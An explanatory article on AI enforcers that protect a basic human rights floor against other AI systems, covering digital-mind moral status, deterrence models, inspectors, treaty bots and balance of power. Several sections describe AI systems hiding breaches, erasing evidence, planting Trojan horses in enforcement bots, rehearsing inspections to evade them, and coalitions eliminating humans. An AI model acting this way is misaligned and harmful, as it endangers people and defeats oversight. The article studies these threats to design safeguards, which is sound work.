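# Mutual policing among digital minds to protect human rights floors

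## Human rights floors and why AI systems might have to enforce them

Mutual policing among digital minds is a proposed way to protect basic human rights if AI systems become more capable than people. AI systems that value those rights for their own sake would detect and punish violations by AI systems that do not. People now secure their rights through courts, police forces and armies run by other people. AI systems might have to take on this role because nobody designed these institutions to restrain a party that thinks thousands of times faster than any judge or soldier and can copy itself at will.

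A digital mind is an AI system that has, or may have, moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake and not merely for their usefulness to others. Exact definitions vary. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, counted only computer systems capable of subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses outwardly observable traits, because it is easier to tell which systems look like moral subjects than which ones are. According to the same paper, digital minds remain largely hypothetical, because current AI systems have moral status only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90%, the chance that they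 will exist by 2030 at 20%, and by 2100 at 65%. The sample probably overrepresents people who already find the subject important, so the figures mainly show what that group thinks.

Moral status and power are separate, so an AI system with no inner life could still overpower people, and a digital mind with strong moral claims could be helpless. Human rights are hardest to protect when AI systems are strong enough to ignore them and have moral claims that give them an argument for doing so.

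### What the floor contains

A human rights floor is a minimum of protection for every human that no rival claim may override. Moral philosophy has a close relative in "full moral status", the standing that most people ascribe to ordinary adult humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes its core as a very stringent presumption against destroying a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. For a world that humans share with digital minds, a floor would have to include at least these protections:

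- No one may kill a human, whether for gain, for the good of other minds or as a by-product of some larger project.
- No one may torture a human, experiment on one without consent, or use a human body as raw material.
- No one may enslave a human, or confine one outside the law.
- No one may rewrite a human's motives by force or by overwhelming manipulation.
- Every human has food, water, shelter, energy, medical care and surroundings in which a human body can survive.

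Equal treatment would not guarantee the material part of this list. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a universal basic income. If digital minds multiply quickly and have an equal claim to the income, an equal payment per head must fall towards the sum that keeps a digital mind running, which may be too little to keep a human alive. Humans could then starve even though nobody had discriminated against them, so the floor has to be based on what human bodies need.

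The list includes protection of the mind because of a later paper by the same two researchers, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023). They expect that powerful AI systems might easily persuade humans, and that neurotechnology will allow fairly fine control over human motivation. They suggest restricting some kinds of mental modification and strengthening standards of informed consent. Without such safeguards, a person could be persuaded to give up every other protection.

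The floor is deliberately modest. It does not give humans a majority in parliament, a guarantee of their present property or a fixed share of future growth. Bostrom and Shulman aim higher when they ask what humanity should get from a good outcome. They find a plausible case for giving everybody a fantastically good life, a weaker case for giving each person a quadrillionth of all the resources in the accessible universe, and a still weaker case for leaving something like 10% of resources and wealth with existing humanity. Someone could reject all three proposals and still accept the floor.

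### Why a digital mind might claim more than a human

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two kinds of being that could have stronger claims than a human. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and a super-patient has superhuman moral status. Suppose a human and a digital mind both need the same unit of electricity. If the digital mind is a super-beneficiary, it has the better claim because it would gain more from the electricity, even if a given gain counts equally for everyone. A super-patient has the better claim even if both would gain the same amount, because its gain counts for more.

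The idea of a super-beneficiary comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much more from any sacrifice than others lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something like the monster, and they list nine routes. Some are speculative, such as pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Others follow from ordinary facts about software. A program can be copied in moments, and a digital mind needs no housing or medicine. It might also run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. In one of their illustrations, the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support 120 months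 of digital life instead of one month of human life, which is a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce.

Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that individual super-beneficiaries would matter soon. They estimated what share of digital welfare would belong, ten years after the first digital mind, to minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. Their most common answer was zero, and the median was 7.5%. Respondents saw little commercial reason to build such minds, and some questioned whether "a thousand times a human's welfare" means anything. But digital minds could still matter collectively if there were enough of them. The same respondents' median forecast was that digital minds would match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Both forecasts are conditional on the first digital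 mind being a machine-learning system built by 2040.

Equal status alone may be enough to put humans under pressure. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on moral standing, combines the common view that beings with human-level practical reason deserve equal consideration with the prediction that AI systems will soon have such reason. It finds the implications radical if these systems are numerous and their wants conflict with those of humans. Under one person, one vote, for example, a large enough population of digital minds would control taxation and property law, even if no one had declared them superior. Digital minds might also raise the matter of rights themselves. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave a median chance of 70% that, within ten years of the first digital mind, at least 10,000 of them would be consistently demanding civil rights.

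### The dispute over post-persons

Philosophers first debated whether a super-patient is possible when discussing humans radically enhanced by genetic or cybernetic technology. They called beings with a higher moral status than persons "post-persons". Because the arguments depend on mental capacities, they also apply to digital minds.

Allen Buchanan held that there is probably no status above personhood. On the Kantian view he favoured, a person is a being that can reason about what to do and take part in practices of mutual accountability. This capacity works as a threshold. Some people reason far better than others, but nobody thinks they count for more, so a being that reasoned better still would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". Buchanan admitted that he might simply be failing to imagine a higher threshold, but he found the idea unconvincing until someone could describe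 one.

Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, answered by distinguishing two sorts of threshold. Past a strong threshold, no improvement makes any difference. Past a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds, since it puts students of quite different ability in the same intermediate Spanish class but also has an advanced class. The equality of all human persons is consistent with either sort of threshold, because the differences among humans may all be moderate. Agar also replied to Buchanan's demand for a description. He argued that humans should not expect to be able to give one, because anyone who truly grasped the reasoning that makes a being a post-person could perform it, and so would be a post-person.

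That removes an objection but gives no reason to believe in a level above persons. Agar's positive argument is inductive. Rocks, sentient animals and persons already occupy three levels, and there is no limit to possible improvement above persons, so he infers that a fourth level is likely. Three cases are weak evidence for this, since we would see the same three levels if persons were the highest.

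Other routes to the same conclusion depend less on that induction. In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) observed that higher moral status follows almost automatically from theories that base status on interests, since a being could have more interests than humans, or more powerful ones. Sparrow found little comfort in the Kantian view either, because post-persons might develop their own practices of giving reasons, make participation in them the test of personhood, and regard adult humans roughly as adults now regard children. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel grants the force of the threshold view but raises a problem it does not address. A digital mind might split into a hundred copies in the morning and merge again at night. It is unclear how much such a mind would count for under "one person, one point", and some ways of settling this would give it more weight than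 a single human.

Agar concluded that people should not create post-persons. Most moralities already permit sacrificing a few persons to avert a catastrophe. Agar also feared "supreme opportunities", in which higher beings could permissibly sacrifice humans to obtain benefits, much as medical researchers now sacrifice monkeys. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, questioned the analogy. Agar had assumed that post-persons would treat humans only in morally justified ways, but people often mistreat monkeys, so the fate of monkeys shows little about how humans would fare under just superiors. Douglas suggested that justice might require post-persons to compensate humans in full, and added that the richness of post-persons' own lives might outweigh any uncompensated harm. The second reply would not reassure someone who wants a human rights floor,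 because a floor is meant to block that kind of reasoning.

Uncertainty about moral status would not protect humans. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) imagines a rescuer who can save either a human or a cognitively superior being, but not both, and who does not know whether the superior being has higher status. Saving the superior being cannot be wrong, since at worst the two are equals, but saving the human might be, so the rescuer should let the human die. A human rights floor could perhaps be compatible with that verdict in a single emergency. But if the same reasoning were applied to food or energy, a mere suspicion of higher status would be enough to decide every allocation against humans.

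This dispute is unresolved, but the case for a floor does not depend on who is right. Sparrow argued that what matters most is whether post-persons would be likely to sacrifice humans, whatever the justification, and cited how humans treat animals, including primates with a fair claim to be persons. That evidence is suggestive at best, since people may be able to choose the motives of the minds they build. Sparrow's point is still more useful here than the dispute because it shifts the question from what digital minds would be entitled to do to what would stop them.

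### What a floor would cost the stronger party

One reason for optimism is that the floor could be very cheap. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources:

| Policy | Humans | Super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

A total utilitarian wants the largest sum of well-being, regardless of whose it is. If super-beneficiaries turn resources into well-being at a steady rate, giving them 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% is about 99.99% as good, on this view, as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans judge differently, because a million times the wealth does not make a person's life a million times better. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world richer by many orders of magnitude, and they suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, the same split might be 90% or more as good as giving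 humans everything. If total wealth rose to a million times its present level, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what humanity has now. Their later paper's figure of a quadrillionth per person comes to only about 0.0008% of the total for eight billion people.

A 0.01% share would be enough for humans only after a lot of growth, though. If total wealth were ten thousand times what it is now, that share would only equal what humans already have, and at a hundred times, it would be a hundredth of what they have. During the early transition, while digital minds and humans still compete for the same power stations and land, a floor would require a much larger share.

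Shulman and Bostrom recommend C partly as a hedge against moral error and partly as a bargain. Suppose C is worth 90% of A to humans, total defeat is worth nothing to either side, and we ignore losses from the fight itself. Humans should then prefer C to a contest unless their chance of winning is above 90%, and the super-beneficiaries should prefer it unless theirs is above 99.99%, so both sides do better by settling at most odds. But the bargain fails when humans are weakest, because a party that is certain to win and puts no value on human lives gains 0.01% by taking everything. The floor requires the super-beneficiaries to give up so little that it is easy to agree on while humans still have something to bargain with. Once humans lose that bargaining power, the floor has to be maintained some other way.

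### Three ways to protect the floor

Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both flourish than to find an arrangement that will still protect humans once digital minds have "outnumbered and outpaced" them. There are broadly three candidates for such an arrangement.

Humans could enforce the floor themselves, with laws, inspectors and the power to shut systems down. While people remain the stronger party, this has the advantage that nobody has to trust a machine's motives. It fails as digital minds become more powerful. An inspector who needs a week to read what a digital mind did in a second cannot police it, and a government that depends on digital minds for its income and defence cannot credibly threaten them. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often in digital time as they historically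 have in human time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to reach old age.

Alternatively, every powerful AI system could endorse the floor, meaning that it values the floor for its own sake and not only because it benefits from respecting it or is compelled to. No one would then need to enforce the floor. The weakness of this approach is that it allows no exceptions. If a thousand powerful systems each had an independent 99% chance of endorsing the floor, we would expect about 990 to endorse it, but the chance that all of them would is roughly one in 23,000. Because software is so easy to copy, a single exception could also become many.

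The remaining candidate is mutual policing, in which some AI systems, the enforcers, endorse the floor and act against any system that breaches it. They mainly have to watch non-endorsers, which place no value on the floor and would breach it if they gained by it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar, creating a supermajority of digital minds motivated to uphold the arrangement, including when designing their successors. In a later paper, they add "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement, and note that exact copying could keep such enforcers committed to minority rights for a very long time, but could also preserve tyranny in the same way.

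AI enforcers would have considerable advantages for a weak humanity. They would work at the speed of the systems they police, and they could follow reasoning that no human can and multiply as fast as their opponents. In the example of the thousand systems, ten non-endorsers would ruin a plan that relies on universal endorsement, but a plan that relies on enforcers would still have 990 systems to oppose them. The example generously assumes that each system's chance of failure is independent. Systems that share a training method may well share its failures, in which case the 990 could be on the wrong side. People would also have to do their hardest work early, when they choose which minds to build, rather than in every later confrontation with more capable minds.

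Mutual policing depends on the enforcers, and it is uncertain whether they could win or would stay loyal to the humans they protect. They may outnumber the systems that don't endorse human rights but have less computing power, fewer weapons or less control of infrastructure, and their opponents need not fight fairly. Even enforcers that can win may come to have more in common with the digital minds they police than with humans, who are slower and poorer and can offer them little in return. The scheme also still depends on some AI systems valuing human rights. People turn to it because they cannot count on every system to do so, but someone still has to create enough systems that do and tell them apart from the rest.

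## What an enforcing system has to do

An AI system can respect the human rights floor perfectly and still do nothing for a human whose rights another system is violating. Suppose that 990 of the thousand systems in the earlier example would never harm anyone but would ignore what other systems do. The ten non-endorsers would then meet no resistance. Mutual policing needs systems that enforce the floor as well as comply with it, and developers could easily build systems that only comply.

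### Complying with a rule and enforcing it

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a prominent proposal by legal scholars, argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their users order them to, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The paper defines AI agents as systems that do computer work as well as human experts. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that serves the user's interests. A henchman still avoids offences that investigators could easily detect and trace, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. If the law in question is the human rights floor, a henchman is a non-endorser acting for its user.

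A law-following agent has better motives, but its commitment covers only its own actions. If it learns that another system is poisoning a city's water, it breaks no law by carrying on with its bookkeeping, unless some law obliges it to step in. Lawmakers could create such a duty, and company law offers a precedent. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that company directors have to watch for violations by others in the company as well as obey the law themselves. They also suggest a milder measure, in which government AI agents would refuse to deal with any agent that cannot prove it is law-following. Lawbreakers would then lose business without anyone having to catch them in the act, but the measure would do little against a system that owns its own power stations and factories.

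An enforcer has to value the human rights floor itself, whether or not current law includes it. Even a duty to intervene would not be enough for an agent that only follows the law. If digital minds came to control legislation and repealed the protections for humans, that agent would have no protections left to enforce. *Law-Following AI* lists a similar problem among its open questions, which is that law-following agents could become instruments of repression under an authoritarian government.

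*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes an attitude closer to what an enforcer needs. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that people who accept a law use it to judge other people's behaviour as well as their own. An AI system with this attitude would at least recognise another system's breach as wrong, but it might not intervene, because stopping a breach may take substantial resources.

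Too much zeal would also be dangerous. An enforcer that cared only about minimizing breaches might breach the floor itself, for example by killing one human to save two or imprisoning a whole town to protect it. Enforcers therefore need to follow the law themselves as well as be willing to act against others.

### From a breach to a sanction

An enforcing system first has to detect breaches. A massacre is hard to miss, but a slow fall in a region's food supply might be mistaken for ordinary economic change, and a campaign that persuades people to be content living in confinement might pass for ordinary politics. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI henchmen to be good at hiding. These AIs could work across borders behind software that conceals their identity, erase memories that would have served as evidence, and forge or destroy records, perhaps leaving fewer traces than a human would. Bostrom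 and Shulman say society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers.

Watching that much hardware is itself a threat to liberty. Kolt warns that AI enforcers working at superhuman speed could discover and punish even trivial offences, which would crush civil disobedience and obstruct legal reform. The floor protects liberty too, so enforcers with an unlimited mandate might breach it. Limiting them to a short list of serious violations would help, but an inspector may still have to search everything on a computer to check for them.

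After finding a breach, the enforcer has to work out who was responsible. Investigators can sometimes trace a cyberattack today, but Bostrom and Shulman think it is unclear whether this will become easier or harder, and they expect the world to be less stable if it becomes harder. Copying adds to the difficulty, because if one of ten thousand identical copies cuts off a hospital's power, investigators may be able to identify the program but not the copy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share responsibilities, just as the law holds people responsible for what they did earlier in their lives. The enforcer would then only have to identify the group of related copies, but it would be punishing some that took no part.

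Deciding whether an event was a breach can be just as hard. Killing for gain is an easy case, but it is harder to say when higher electricity prices deprive people of the energy they need, or when persuasion becomes overwhelming. Criminal liability usually also depends on what the accused intended, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. *Law-Following AI* suggests counting an act as a violation if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm, which avoids this dispute. The test suits the floor, which protects people from the by-products of larger projects as well as from deliberate attacks.

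An enforcing system also has to interpret the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways an agent could decide whether its own planned action is legal, and an enforcer judging other systems would face the same choice. It could rely on its own reading of the law, which might be wildly unorthodox, or predict what a court would decide. An agent that predicts the court's decision would have to ignore some facts, such as its own ability to bribe or intimidate the judges.

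Kolt adds two reasons to doubt the verdicts of AI judges. Developers will probably build most agents on a few models, so agents that seem independent may misread a rule in the same way. AI systems also have an opportunity to be lenient when they interpret or enforce rules that bind them, as enforcers would, since the floor binds them too.

After the verdict comes the sanction. The possibilities that Kolt lists include disabling an agent, striking it off a register, banning it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, and modifying or destroying it. Kolt sees three obstacles:

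- Developers and users may not want to build in penalties that could cost them business.
- Humans may be unable to disable agents that are more capable than they are.
- The threat may not deter an AI agent, whose motives could be very unlike those of a person or a company.

Strong enough AI enforcers would remove the second obstacle but not the third, because whether a threat deters a system depends on what that system cares about.

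### When a sanction deters

A non-endorser that weighs costs against benefits will hold back if it expects to lose more from a breach than it gains. The reasoning is the same as in economic models of crime. Let *d* be the probability that enforcers detect a breach, *a* the probability that they trace a detected breach to the right system, *S* the size of the sanction and *G* the gain from the breach. Deterrence then requires

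*d* × *a* × *S* > *G*

Suppose a breach would gain a system 10 units of whatever it values, enforcers detect 60% of breaches, and they trace half of those they detect. The system faces a 30% chance of punishment (0.6 × 0.5), so the sanction must exceed 10 ÷ 0.3, or about 33. The threat has to be more than three times as large as the prize because offenders usually get away with it. The required sanction changes a good deal with the quality of the investigation:

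| Chance of detection | Chance of tracing a detected breach | Chance of punishment | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 19 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 167 |

The last row shows why attribution is a concern. If offenders learn to hide their involvement and enforcers can trace only a tenth of the breaches they detect, the sanction has to be five times as large as before.

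Enforcers cannot increase sanctions without limit, because no system can lose more than everything it values. Suppose everything a system values is worth 30 to it, and a breach would gain it 10 but carry a 30% chance of punishment. Even the threat of total ruin would not deter it, since its expected loss would be only 9. In such cases enforcers have to make the breach impossible, or at least much less profitable.

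Punishing innocent systems also weakens deterrence. Suppose enforcers do this 10% of the time. Committing a breach then raises the risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, so the sanction has to exceed 50. If enforcers punished the innocent as often as the guilty, no sanction would deter anyone. All these figures hold only if enforcers can carry out their threats, which depends on their power relative to the offender's.

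### Why an enforcer would bother

The enforcer has a calculation of its own to make. If *V* is the value it places on the breach prevented and *C* is the cost of acting, it will act only if

*V* > *C*

Suppose an enforcer would lose 4 units by stopping an attack on a town, counting computing time, damage and the risk of retaliation. If it values the town's safety at 20, it will act. A law-following system might never be willing to attack the town itself but place no value on stopping others from doing so, in which case *V* is zero and it won't intervene. Refusing a bribe to look away adds the amount of the bribe to what an enforcer loses by acting, so it will act only if *V* exceeds the total.

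Having many enforcers does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Suppose each thinks there is a 90% chance that another will stop the attack. Its own intervention would then make a difference only one time in ten, so the expected value of acting falls from 20 to 2, which is less than the 4 it gives up by acting. Every enforcer might value the town's safety and still leave the job to another. Giving each enforcer responsibility for particular places or systems would reduce this temptation, as long as someone checks that it does its share.

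*An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (Axelrod, 1986) simulates what happens when enforcers shirk. Each of twenty agents could commit an offence that gained it 3 points and took 1 point from every other agent. Any agent that saw the offence could punish the offender, who then lost 9 points while the punisher lost 2. More successful strategies spread to the next generation. Agents that left punishment to others avoided losing those 2 points, so punishment tended to die out and offences became normal. Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which agents also punished those who saw an offence and let it pass. Offending became rare in all five 100-generation runs with this rule.

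That success was mostly temporary. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) repeated the simulation a thousand times for up to a million generations, and the norm against offending usually collapsed in the long run. Once offending was rare, hardly anyone was likely to see the few offences that remained, so an agent that saw one and did nothing was unlikely to be caught. Willingness to punish gradually faded, and then offending returned. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for failing to punish, and the punisher's loss from imposing it, to a tenth of their original values, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from an offence from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost every run, because more frequent offences gave agents that failed to punish more chances to be caught.

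These agents had no values and punished only to avoid being punished themselves, so the result is better evidence about enforcers that have stopped caring about the floor. It does not predict how enforcers that endorse the floor would behave. Enforcers could gradually stop caring if the owners of AI systems decide which ones to copy, since a system that does not police others is cheaper to run. This decline would be hardest to notice during a long period without breaches. Staged breaches might reveal which enforcers still respond, although a capable enforcer might recognize a drill.

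### Copies that accept their own destruction

The deterrence condition assumes that the system committing the breach wants to avoid punishment. People nearly always do, which is why the threat of prison can deter them. According to Bostrom and Shulman, this assumption fails for groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a collective goal.

Digital minds could form such groups because copies can share a goal that isn't about themselves. Copies that want to survive each want something different, their own survival, but copies that want more factories all want the same thing. A copy that wants only more factories loses very little when enforcers delete it, as long as the others keep building.

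Suppose one of these copies commits the breach in the example above, which gains the group 10 units, and the punishment is deletion. If the group loses 0.1 units when it replaces a deleted copy, a 30% chance of deletion is an expected loss of 0.03 units. Even certain deletion would mean a loss of only 0.1 units, so better detection and attribution would not deter the breach.

Competition might produce such groups even if nobody set out to create them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) examined evolutionary pressures on software that imitates human brains closely enough to replace human workers. These pressures would favour groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves. Shulman argued that these "superorganisms" could make it more likely that human values would be overridden, but might also help to solve global coordination problems.

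Sanctions would therefore have to hurt something the group cares about. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming them at the group's goals or at whoever created its members. To deter the factory builders, enforcers could threaten to dismantle factories worth more than 33 units instead of threatening to delete a copy. They would need to know what the group wants, which it has every reason to hide, and be able to reach its assets. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group spread across several countries may be able to withstand anything a single state does to it. Punishing creators is simpler, but it can only deter people who are still around and have something to lose.

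Enforcers could have the same strength. If an enforcer's goal is for humans to be safe, not for itself to survive to protect them, it can treat its own destruction as a minor loss and replace destroyed copies with new ones. It would then be hard to intimidate, and *C* in its own calculation would be low. But if neither side can frighten the other, threats become mostly useless, and enforcers have to rely on finding and stopping breaches before they happen.

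### Inspectors that forget and inspectors anyone can read

Prevention requires access to other systems' hardware, and owners have legitimate reasons to refuse it. The hardware might hold a digital mind's private thoughts and the trade secrets its income depends on. Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to the machine, report whether criminal activity is taking place, and then erase its memory of everything else it saw, which a human inspector cannot do.

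An inspector that forgets what it saw protects the innocent, but its mistakes are hard to find. If it reports that a machine is clean, nobody can later question it about what it overlooked. Someone could send in a second inspector and compare their reports, but this is useful only if the inspectors have different weaknesses.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the inspector's source code could be open, so that all parties could verify how it works. This would help reassure a digital mind that the inspector is not a spy, and humans that it is not secretly on the digital mind's side. Humans might still not understand the inspector, though. *Law-Following AI* notes that the mathematical workings of current AI systems are easy to observe but not necessarily easy to understand.

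Openness would also help anyone with something to hide. In a different context, Bostrom and Shulman note that attackers with exact copies of a digital mind could find its psychological weaknesses by experiment and then exploit them in every other copy. A non-endorser with a copy of the inspector could rehearse an inspection millions of times until it found a way to pass. Keeping part of the inspector secret would make this harder, but then humans and digital minds could no longer check all of it.

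### Treaty bots that both sides can trust

Unlike an inspector, which only reports, a treaty bot also enforces the agreement. Bostrom and Shulman think that for many purposes such a bot would need at least human-level general intelligence. It could then enforce terms that require judgement, which is difficult to do through an ordinary contract. A treaty protecting humans would need such terms, since nobody can list in advance every way of taking away a person's liberty. A treaty bot committed to minority rights could deal with methods its designers never thought of.

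Each side would need a reason to trust the bot. Humans would worry that it was secretly loyal to the digital minds, and the digital minds would worry that humans meant to use it to dominate them. Bostrom and Shulman describe two ways for rivals to build a bot that both could trust.

One option is for humans and digital minds to build the enforcement bot together, in such a way that both sides can understand every part. This fails if either side cannot detect a "Trojan horse", meaning a hidden function or weakness that the other has planted. Suppose the digital minds contribute the component that interprets camera images. It passes every test, but fails to detect violence whenever a rare pattern appears in the image. If humans cannot follow the design well enough to find the flaw, they will approve a bot that the digital minds can disable at will.

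The other approach is for the less able side to design the bot and the more able side to inspect it. Humans would not have to search for hidden functions, because they would have written everything themselves, and the digital minds could check that it contained no trap. Bostrom and Shulman note that this fails if the less able side cannot design a bot good enough for the job. A bot simple enough for humans to design might be unable to police minds that think far faster than its designers. The inspection may also give humans false confidence, because the digital minds might find a weakness, keep quiet about it, and accept the bot because they know how to evade it.

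Humans who are much less able than digital minds will therefore probably end up with either a capable bot they cannot check or one they understand but that is too weak. Their prospects are better if they act early, while the gap in ability is small. But a bot that is adequate then will fall behind unless it improves. Copying it exactly would preserve its limitations along with its commitments. If more capable minds upgrade it, humans again have to look for Trojan horses in a design they may not understand.

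Humans could ask AI systems they already trust for help. *Law-Following AI* describes using trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones as among the most promising ideas in AI safety. A trusted assistant might find the flaw in the camera component. But humans would need good grounds for trusting the assistant, and if they had a way to establish that it was trustworthy, they might be able to use the same method on the treaty bot directly.

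Humans could also build their own enforcers instead of a bot that both sides trust. Bostrom and Shulman expect this to be easier, because people could trust the system for ordinary reasons, such as confidence in everyone who worked on it. They also want several groups in society to jointly supervise any AI security force, since whoever controls one could use it to stage a coup. Digital minds would have little reason to submit to enforcers built by humans alone, so these enforcers would have to be strong enough to act without the digital minds' consent.

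## How the distribution of power decides whether enforcers can win

An enforcer that detects a breach, traces it and wants to stop it must also be strong enough to do so. Strength here means whatever decides a conflict between AI systems, such as computing power, skill, weapons and control of factories or networks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that a nation's power will depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. The same should be true of the systems themselves, so an enforcer as clever as its opponent but with a tenth of the chips would be much weaker.

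### Balance, plurality and dominance

A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no system or likely coalition can overpower the rest. In 1942, the political scientist Quincy Wright described it as a system that keeps every state convinced that if it attacked, "it would encounter an invincible combination of the others" (quoted in Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, *System stability and the balance of power*). This combination does not have to exist in advance, because it forms against whichever state attacks.

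A balance among AI systems depends more on how equal their power is than on how many systems there are. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts futures in which a single AI takes over with futures that contain many AIs of "varying but roughly equivalent power". If one system out of a hundred controls 60% of all power, it can defeat the other ninety-nine combined.

If the enforcers together hold 60% of the power, they can punish any breach without help. They could also overpower everyone else if they stopped caring about the human rights floor.

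The AI researcher Katja Grace, writing about whether law could protect humans from much stronger robots, starts from the condition that no agent is stronger than the rest combined. An agent stronger than that has no reason to fear the law, because it holds most of the power by itself. If no agent is that strong, it still matters how many agents share the power. Grace considers a group as strong as everyone else combined, and expects it to organize a takeover much more easily if it has three members than if it has millions. If each conspirator had a 1% chance of giving the plot away, three would have a 97% chance of keeping it secret, and a thousand would have almost none. Grace argues that the law could protect even powerless humans, as long as enough powerful agents uphold it.

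Counting agents is harder with software than with people. A million copies that share a goal should count as one power, because they do not have to persuade each other to join a plot. Bostrom and Shulman describe self-sacrificing groups of this kind. If three developers' models run as 50 million, 30 million and 20 million copies, there are three powers instead of 100 million, and the largest is as strong as the other two combined. Copies with different owners, instructions and memories might come to want different things, but relying on that would be reckless because a single flaw in training could affect all of them.

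### Whom a balance protects

*Balance of Power and System Stability* explains that game theorists call a system of states stable when each state can guarantee its own survival. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, showed that systems of two to five states competing for a fixed total of resources can all be stable. Three is in one sense the most stable number, and among the distributions of power that lead to peace, the more stable ones are unequal.

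A later model by the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, which Polborn and Polborn (2025) summarize in *Power Consolidation*, shows how distrust can keep such a system stable. Suppose three rulers have 40, 35 and 25 units of power, and the stronger side always wins. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker ruler foresees this and refuses to join the attack, so all three survive.

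Treaty bots could remove this protection. If a bot could enforce a promise never to turn on an ally, the rulers with 35 and 25 units could safely eliminate the one with 40. Wagner similarly found that, among states, a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable. Humans who want treaty bots to protect the floor would therefore have to worry about what other agreements the technology would allow.

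A balance of power also protects only parties whose strength affects it. Polborn and Polborn give an example with four rulers who have 20, 11, 7 and 3 units. The weakest survives because the three smaller rulers together have 21 units against the strongest ruler's 20. Without the weakest, the other two would have only 18 and would soon be eliminated. Suppose instead that humans have 0.01 units in a world where three AI systems have 40, 35 and 25. The three systems would remain stable without the humans, so the model implies that they would eliminate the humans and divide what they had. Stability among the systems would not prevent this, just as European empires could avoid war with each other while partitioning Africa.

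Humans are likely to end up in this position if AI systems keep improving. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that any fixed amount of damage humans can do to AI shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. If humans can destroy 10 units of output, they can threaten half of an AI economy that produces 20 units, but only 0.5% of one that produces 2,000. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful in *The Polarity Problem*, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. But that helps humans only if two rival alliances are so evenly matched that a very weak ally could decide the outcome.

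Enforcers could fill this gap by responding to an attack on humans as a state responds to an attack on its own territory. Humans would then not need to be a power themselves. The balance would still have to include enough enforcers, and the usual idealizations in balance-of-power models would matter more. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, compare their model, in which a balance of power preserves every state, to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

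### When neutral systems decide the outcome

Suppose enforcers hold 35% of all power and violators, meaning non-endorsers that have breached the floor, hold 25%. The remaining 40% belongs to neutral systems, which place no value on the floor and join whichever side they expect to win. No group has a majority, but the enforcers are stronger than the violators. Neutral systems that look only at current strength will therefore join the enforcers, who win by 75% to 25%.

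The enforcers' lead of 35 points to 25 is fragile because each neutral system also has to guess what the others will do. If it hears that all the others are joining the violators, it should expect the violators to win by 65 to 35, which gives it a reason to join them too. The enforcers need just over 15 of the neutral systems' 40 points for a majority, while the violators need just over 25. A convincing rumour could overcome that advantage. Enforcers could reduce this risk by making their strength visible and announcing early which breaches they will fight over.

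An advantage for attackers can reverse the result. If attacking multiplies strength by 1.5, violators with a strength of 25 who strike first have an effective strength of 37.5 against the enforcers' 35. Neutral systems then join the violators because they expect them to win. This happens whenever the multiplier exceeds 1.4, which is 35 divided by 25. A defender's advantage of the same size would protect enforcers from attack, but it would work against them when they have to attack, for example to free people whom violators are holding in a fortified city.

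| Who attacks | Who has the 1.5 multiplier | Enforcers' strength | Violators' strength | Side neutral systems join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | Attacker | 35 | 37.5 | Violators |
| Violators | Defender | 52.5 | 25 | Enforcers |
| Enforcers | Attacker | 52.5 | 25 | Enforcers |
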